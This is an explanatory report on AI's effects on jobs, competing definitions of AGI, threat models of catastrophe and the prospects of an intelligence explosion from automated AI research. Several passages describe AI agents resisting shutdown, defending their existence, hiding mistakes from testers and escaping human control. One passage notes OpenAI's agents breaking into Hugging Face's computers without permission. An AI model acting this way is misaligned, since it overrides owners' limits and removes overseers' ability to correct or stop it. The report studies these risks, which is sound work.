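In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes a Stanford study of payroll records that found a similar pattern. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. These comparisons are better evidence than a national total, but the Stanford researchers don't claim to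 have shown that AI was the cause. Expensive borrowing could be another explanation, for example, because it hurts technology companies more than most and they also use a lot of AI.

Call centres are a good test because chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a fall, and the latest drop was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work but has fallen behind it since ChatGPT came out. This is consistent with chatbots replacing people, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the decline.

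The Philippines, where call centres are a major industry, seems to show the opposite. Its contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4%. Torsten Slok, an economist quoted in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, thinks AI is helping the industry expand. Both sets of figures could be right, since companies may be moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones while employing fewer people in total. The Straits Times also notes that Philippine firms might have hired more people without AI.

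Other evidence suggests AI's overall effect on employment is still small. In June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement of workers was still limited.

So far the data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than predictions of sudden mass unemployment. A fall of about 5% in nearly three years, in one of the most exposed occupations, is slow. But the data can't show that the change will stay slow, because the early years would look reassuring even if wages were going to collapse suddenly later, as Korinek and Suh describe.

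### Could AI remove the obstacles itself?

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that new technologies spread slowly because people take time to adapt, and AI might not need to wait for people. A company doesn't redesign its office when it hires an accountant. An AI accountant that could read the same emails, use the same software and ask colleagues when it was unsure could start right away. If existing companies hesitated, new ones staffed mostly by AI could undercut them. AI could also build the products, train the remaining staff and draft applications to regulators. The history of electricity may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because electricity couldn't rewire factories itself.

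Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles have nothing to do with ability. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would be better at the job. Yet official projections have the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be anything radiologists have been shown to do better than AI. He expects most human work to become telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

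A Google demonstration in May 2026 provides evidence for both sides. Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, so specifying the job may have taken a lot of work. They also accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. If agents learn to write the specification too, people will have less of the work that Narayanan expects them to keep.

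How much this matters depends on whether AI can do nearly all of a process or all of it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites economists who find that the two have very different effects on growth, because the steps that machines can't do hold back everything else. Past technologies always left such steps to people. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong where the remaining step is a patient's recovery or a judge's signature, but weaker for software, since customers mostly care whether a program works and nobody needs a licence to write one.

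Governments could also remove obstacles faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Both want careful reforms, but a government that feared falling behind a rival might abolish useful safety checks along with pointless ones. The delays that protect workers today are partly political choices, and companies that expect to profit from AI will lobby to change them.

Even if diffusion does take decades, that would mainly count against the claim that obedient AGI would quickly upset society. It would have less bearing on the claim that an AI could escape from a laboratory, because an escaped AI wouldn't need customers to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that someone could agree with only one of them. Their case against the escape claim depends on whether ordinary controls will hold against much more capable systems, which can't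 be judged from employment figures.

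## Whether AGI is a real threshold, and whether the danger depends on it

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

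AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on a test. If AI becomes dangerous when it reaches AGI, the lack of an agreed test is alarming, because nobody could tell whether we had passed that point. If the danger depends on something else, it matters much less who is right about Astra.

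### Rival definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions. For example, if governments started paying parents to look after their own children, there would be more economically valuable work that machines can't do, and AGI would be further away by that definition even if the machines stayed the same.

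In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AGI by level instead of treating it as something a system either is or isn't. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels: a "Competent" AGI performs as well as the median skilled adult at most tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The lowest level is "Emerging" AGI, which includes the chatbots of about 2024. Breadth is a separate measure, so the Go program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso but a narrow one.

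*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's thinking. Drawing on the tests psychologists give to people, it divides thinking into ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and counts only a score of 100% as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
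| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the equal weights are a choice. If storing memories counted double, GPT-5's score would fall to 52%. They also warn that a model could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend looking at the whole profile of scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the battery leaves out autonomous action, so a system could in principle get full marks by only answering questions.

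Shane Legg uses a lower threshold, minimal AGI, which is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he would test a system on all the typical tasks, then give teams with full access to its workings months to find something it can't do. Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old amounts to a prediction that Astra would fail this test.

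For several years, the definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Under a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when the only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter. A 2023 agreement said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause is no longer in effect.

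A profit test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it doesn't measure general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. After the companies dropped the clause, Brockman no longer needed a precise definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

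### Three verdicts on the same models

In late 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Nobody has published a full rating of them under any of these definitions, so the judgements below are based on what they and their immediate predecessors can do.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | The models do a great deal of programming and office work, but GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer, and chatbots can't lay bricks or turn a patient in bed | Not AGI |
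| DeepMind's levels | The models beat most skilled people at mathematics and many kinds of programming, and are less reliable elsewhere | AGI, probably somewhere between "Emerging" and "Competent" |
| The battery of ten abilities | The models would probably score well above GPT-5, but one that can't store new memories can't get more than 90% | Not AGI |

The verdict on DeepMind's levels is the least certain. Showing that a model is "Competent" requires comparing it with skilled adults on a representative set of tasks. DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack good comparisons with people. The verdict on the battery could change if developers solve the memory problem, though AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists it among the hardest remaining problems.

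The software around a model can also change the result. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Its November successor scored 70.3% and 100%. Deciding whether Astra is AGI therefore requires deciding whether the extra software is part of Astra. The higher score is probably more relevant to the danger, because a determined user would run the model with that software.

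Some people think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that generality is separate from level of intelligence, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He also co-wrote, with Richards, the 2023 article that called extinction by AI very unlikely, so he evidently doesn't think AGI has to bring catastrophe.

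### Is AGI a good goal for research?

For Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, the confusion is a reason to stop organising the field around AGI. They describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- Illusion of consensus. People use the same word and assume they want the same thing. OpenAI's charter and its $100 billion profit test both defined "AGI", but a company could pass either one and fail the other.
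- Supercharging bad science. Vague concepts let researchers claim more than they measured. One team described a model that could link objects to their wider visual context as showing evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality. Researchers treat a choice about values as a purely technical one. Proposals for a mathematical measure of "universal intelligence" do this when they don't discuss which abilities are worth having.
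- Goal lottery. A goal wins through luck or incentives. Researchers compete for the top score on popular benchmarks because it brings money and prestige, even when the score is a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.
- Generality debt. Developers use a tool's flexibility as a reason to put off deciding what it is for. They may then test it on a grab bag of tasks that don't match what its users need.
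- Normalised exclusion. People whom AI affects, and experts in other fields, have little say in its goals. Image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015, and companies still hadn't properly fixed the problem more than eight years later.

Most of these problems would exist without AGI, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept. Researchers chased benchmarks long before companies promised AGI, and the gorilla error came from a narrow system. The paper gives good reasons to think talk of AGI makes the traps worse, but doesn't measure how much.

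An alternative is to define AGI better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that this might help, and credit Morris's levels with avoiding some of the confusion. But they argue that AGI appeals mainly because it gives the whole field one goal, whereas they want many specific ones, and that the term is now so hyped that no definition could fix it.

That is a persuasive argument against a single goal, but it leaves room for some researchers to pursue AGI. A field with many goals would have had a place for them even in the 1990s, when AGI was unfashionable. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, told Musser that people who talked about building thinking machines were considered nutcases then.

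People often cite the paper alongside a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which AI Now cited for researchers' doubts about scaling. In the poll, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose AGI. So most of the researchers who answered don't see AGI as the field's overriding purpose, though they could still want it built with acceptable risks. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until people have a way to fully control such systems.

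Neither the paper nor the poll shows whether AGI would be dangerous. Pursuing a thoroughly confused goal can still be dangerous. Some alchemists, for example, probably poisoned themselves with mercury.

### Would anything sudden happen?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even if everyone agreed on a definition, reaching AGI would have no immediate consequences for businesses, governments or safety.

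They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and because it changed the war almost at once. With AGI, they argue, no particular level of ability stands out as the one that matters, and the effects would take decades to spread. Being first also wouldn't give a country a lasting lead, because the knowledge needed to build models spreads within months.

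They also explain why definitions keep failing. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to identify it by looking at the system:

- A definition based on effects, like OpenAI's, describes the world as much as the machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on patients.
- A definition based on humanlike inner workings is hard to check, and AI may transform the economy without meeting it.
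- A definition based on test scores is easy to check, but developers can build systems that pass the tests and aren't much use.

The history of the Microsoft contract supports their argument. Before April 2026, declaring AGI would have had large consequences for two companies, but only because of the terms of their contract. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, the announcement triggered nothing. This is only weak evidence that AGI itself would change little, because Astra isn't AGI on two of the three definitions in the table.

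The natural reply is that a blurred boundary can still separate safe from dangerous. No single drink turns a safe driver into a dangerous one, yet a driver who has had ten is dangerous. Similarly, there may be no particular day when AI becomes able to escape human control, but a chatbot from 2020 clearly couldn't and a superintelligence perhaps could. The case for fearing AI therefore doesn't require a sudden jump, as long as the danger rises a lot over some range of ability and there is reason to think developers are heading into that range.

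Kapoor and Narayanan think AI becomes dangerous when people give it power, and that people can refuse to do that however capable it gets. But a capable enough agent may be able to take power that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's computers, but they were good enough at hacking to get in. Better security would make that harder, so how much capability is dangerous depends partly on the defences.

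The blurred boundary of AGI is a bigger problem for rules than for arguments. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. If he is right, some project may already meet the condition, but OpenAI could reply that minimal AGI isn't what the charter meant. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the company's 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside.

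Drink-driving laws avoid this problem by limiting blood alcohol, which can be measured and closely tracks the danger. For AI, the first step is to work out what to measure.

### What the danger requires

Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI and matter at least as much. One could engineer a pandemic, another could attack power grids and banks, and a third could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They could do these things without some of the abilities expected of AGI, such as writing a good essay or recognising a tune.

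Critch and Krueger built their 2020 report, ARCHES, around the danger of "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity couldn't stop. They describe three abilities, any of which might be enough to make a system prepotent: developing technology independently, copying itself very fast, and being extremely good at influencing people. Self-copying is the clearest case in which general intelligence isn't necessary, since viruses have killed millions of people without having any intelligence.

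Prepotence is closer than AGI to what people fear, but it is no easier to detect. Critch and Krueger worried that developers might build a prepotent system without recognising it. The only conclusive test would be to release the system and find that people couldn't stop it.

Others prefer the term "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many narrow systems could do this together. The term is useful for economists, but it covers both wonderful and terrible outcomes, and as with other definitions based on effects, we may not know that AI has met it until the change is well under way.

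The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks AI might cause a catastrophe without any single powerful system. She distinguishes a decisive risk, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down. Suppose an AI-assisted attack cuts off a country's electricity. Normally the government would tell people where to find water and heating. But if years of forged videos have led people to distrust official messages, and automation has left many of them poor and angry, the same attack could lead to riots and the fall of the government.

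This could happen with the kinds of AI that already exist, so it usefully links present harms to existential risk. The last step is difficult to establish because countries have recovered from famines, civil wars and the loss of a third of their people to plague. An argument for accumulative risk therefore has to explain why this collapse would spread across the world and never end. Kasirzadeh describes how it might happen but gives little idea of how likely it is.

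The claims in the earlier sections therefore depend on different things:

| Claim | Does it need AI that can do most human work? | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents acquire goals nobody intended | No | Training that rewards the wrong thing, or a goal that fails in new surroundings |
| They seek power to achieve those goals | No | Planning, autonomy and a broad understanding of their situation |
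| People can't stop them | No | Great skill in a few fields such as hacking or persuasion, perhaps helped by wide deployment |
| They can do without people altogether | Yes | The ability to run power stations, chip factories and repairs |
| Wages collapse across the economy | Yes | Machines that can do nearly every task more cheaply than people |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | Only in part | Machines that can replace soldiers, police and officials |
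| Smaller harms accumulate until society collapses | No | Wide deployment |

The economic argument depends on generality more than the others do. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can hold up if people still do enough of the tasks, so a machine that does 80% of jobs could affect wages quite differently from one that does them all. The charter's definition is therefore fairly useful for people worried about work.

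AGI is a poor threshold for people worried about AI escaping human control. Carlsmith's argument has no premise about AGI. The agents he describes have to beat the best humans only at some of the tasks that bring power, and could be very bad at hundreds of ordinary jobs. They might not need to run power stations themselves if they could use payment or threats to get people to do it.

The danger does depend on some generality. The best chess programs have been far better than any human for two decades, but nobody worries that they will resist being switched off, because they represent nothing beyond the game. An agent needs a broad understanding of the world to recognize that being shut down would interfere with its plans. That takes much less than the ability to do most jobs, and language models already have much of the understanding needed. A company could honestly say it was years away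 from AGI while testing agents that had all the abilities the escape argument requires.

A system could also qualify as AGI without being hard to control. It might score 100% on the battery of ten abilities but do nothing until somebody asked it a question, and people could keep it away from anything important.

It would make more sense to test for the specific abilities that matter, such as copying itself to other computers, breaking into a well-defended network or doing AI research without help. Kapoor and Narayanan single out the last of these. They accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that it might bring some of the sudden changes they don't expect from AGI. They also point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI while still being far from recursive self-improvement, or could reach recursive self-improvement before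 it meets the definition.

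## Whether automating AI research would bring a sudden jump

Recursive self-improvement matters to everyone in this debate because it could take away time they are counting on. Carlsmith hopes that smaller failures will come first and that people will respond to them. Workers need years to retrain, and campaigners against present harms have to document a fault before anyone can sue over it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt because they expect change to be slow.

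Suppose testers find that a model hides its mistakes, and developers need six months to work out why and fix it. At the present pace, the newest models would by then be half a year more advanced. If AI were improving ten times as fast, they would be five years more advanced, and the fix might no longer work on them.

Faster research can also increase a danger more than it improves the defence against it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them into one person after another. They expect defenders to keep up better in computer security, where both sides can work at the speed of AI.

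They use Good's term, "intelligence explosion", to mean that AI-driven research produces years of advances in months or less. They think this could happen soon enough that governments should prepare for it now. Their co-authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

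### The feedback loop

An AI system that can do AI research adds to the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can run an improved model almost immediately on chips it already owns, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

An automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 of them on a research task lasting up to eight hours. That is enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert AI researcher would cost no more to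 run than today's agents, and it includes computing power that OpenAI now uses to serve its customers.

As people become less involved in the research, they may lose the skills they need to check it. A model with bad goals could then pass those goals on to its successors without anybody noticing.

### Whether progress speeds up or fizzles out

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Economists measure this with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. In the simplest version, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power.

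Suppose computing power stays fixed, AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.59 times as much work as the one before (2 to the power 1/1.5). Twice as many researchers share that work, so it takes about 79% as long (1.59 ÷ 2). If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and therefore 119% as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

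Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements now double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Starting from there, five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, would go like this:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Third | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
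| Fifth | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Total | about 33 months | 22.5 months | about 15 months |

So a lot depends on whether *r* is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated, which hasn't happened yet.

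The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which is a crude measure. They also had to use data from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. If so, *r* would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those could raise *r*.

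The calculation of the year and a half also makes an odd assumption, that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume less than twice as fast, because people duplicate one another's work, and Chan and colleagues list duplication among the reasons for doubt. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed of progress, the same method, with the same average *r* of about 1.4, would give about 23 months. That would still be a very short time to adapt to a tenfold acceleration, so the correction matters much less than the doubt about *r*.

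### What could get in the way

Even if *r* is above 1, researchers need computing power for experiments. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a very large one, so companies may have to test their ideas at close to full size. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't solve this, because they would make the experiments and the full-sized models more efficient to the same degree. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Computing power is the obstacle most likely to stop an explosion altogether, but the companies hold most of the data needed to settle the question.

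Training data may also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, though, models can learn from which of their own attempts succeed. Some AI research works the same way, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. Biology depends on slow experiments, so an intelligence explosion could produce AI that is superhuman at mathematics and hacking well before it is superhuman at medicine.

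As in the wider economy, a few tasks that are hard to automate could slow down the whole process. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, even if AI did the other nine tenths instantly. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Economic models show that an explosion could still happen if automation advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

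Finally, some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. The largest training runs, for example, can last three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either approach can reduce the delay.

### What the equations do and don't predict

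In the column for *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 22 months in total. Taken literally, the equation implies that software would become infinitely good on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody serious expects this, but the equation can make an explosion seem more abrupt than it could really be.

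In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) traces the problem to the usual equations leaving out the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to be working before it can help to build the next one. If a generation takes at least three months, at most seven fit into 22 months, and seven finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

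A singularity would require the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord adapts an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Real chip factories need time to retool. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, though some could get much shorter.

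This makes a singularity less likely, but it does little to rule out an explosion. Growth can keep getting faster for years without heading for infinity. Ord thinks progress might speed up as machines take over from people, settle at a very high but steady rate once generations can't get any shorter, and level off as the software approaches some limit. That limit could be well below perfect intelligence if the chips or the training data weren't good enough.

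Ord argues that even a tenfold speed-up that never accelerated further would be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year. It would also widen the gap between competitors. A company three months behind the leader would have to make up the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

If he is right, it is also harder to know whether an explosion has begun. Suppose some measure of AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The growth is accelerating, but the same figures could come from a process that will soon level off or from one that will continue for years. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly warns that an explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

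The choice of measure makes this worse. One popular measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. Ord notes that it could in principle rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, though the model might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports another measure, how well the company's models predict text after their first stage of training. This measure ignores the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it could miss a jump there. Kaplan says that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

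### How much of the research AI already does

In February 2025, AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's new code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, since more code isn't necessarily better or more useful code.

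In September Anthropic tried to measure research as well as programming. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had its model Claude study how people and AI carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated how far AI had taken over. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task while people supervised, up from under 1% in February. It didn't do any of the work entirely by itself. The rise is so steep that some of it is probably real, but Anthropic's own model is not an ideal judge of how much it contributes.

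OpenAI reports similar figures. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, according to 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, but decisions about what to work on made up only a tiny part of their output. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will speed up as much as these figures have risen.

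It is hard to turn any of this into a rate of progress. In a March poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was lower. Faster researchers still have to share the same chips, so the company's research speeds up less than they do. In July METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, guessed that research would go twice as fast overall once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, estimates that doubling the speed would require researchers to be about five times as productive. Redwood was arguing against a much higher estimate from Anthropic, which Redwood took to mean about forty times. These guesses are so far apart that the same poll could mean that AI research had already doubled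 in speed or that it had hardly changed.

Direct assessments suggest a roughly twofold speed-up, depending on the comparison. In August Anthropic didn't yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An independent study that METR finished in November found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

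### Can AI do the part that matters?

AI agents are already better than people at some research tasks. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

Anthropic also had a team of agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring system, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

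Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents do research when there is no score to improve. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two papers that weren't yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

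The agents did all the engineering without help. They suggested research directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but abandoned them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When one experiment was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

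Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues published the results in the summer, and developers have released stronger models since, so the results don't show what the best agents could do in December. But they do show why a high score on a fixed task is weak evidence that AI can run a research programme. This year's mathematical proofs don't settle whether it can either, because a computer can check a proof, but there is no similar way to check whether a research question was worth asking.

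Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks that are easy to check and what it can do on open-ended ones. Anthropic agrees that people are still ahead in judgement, but doubts that this will delay progress for long. It argues that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with a really new idea only every few years. If that is right, agents with mediocre judgement could still speed up research a great deal, because each person could direct far more of them.

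Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision was poor, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but it does suggest that models' judgement can improve. The case for an explosion is therefore stronger for work with a clear score, such as making models cheaper to run, than for finding whatever new ideas AGI may still need.

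### When people expect AGI

The heads of AI laboratories expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. Legg's estimate of a 65% chance before 2028 is for minimal AGI, a lower threshold.

Outside forecasters have given much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

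Part of the gap exists because the predictions are about different things. An AI could qualify as minimal AGI while being a worse lawyer than most lawyers, but under the institute's definition, a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date. The forecasters also answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical proofs. Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased models, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they work for a company that benefits when people believe AGI is close.

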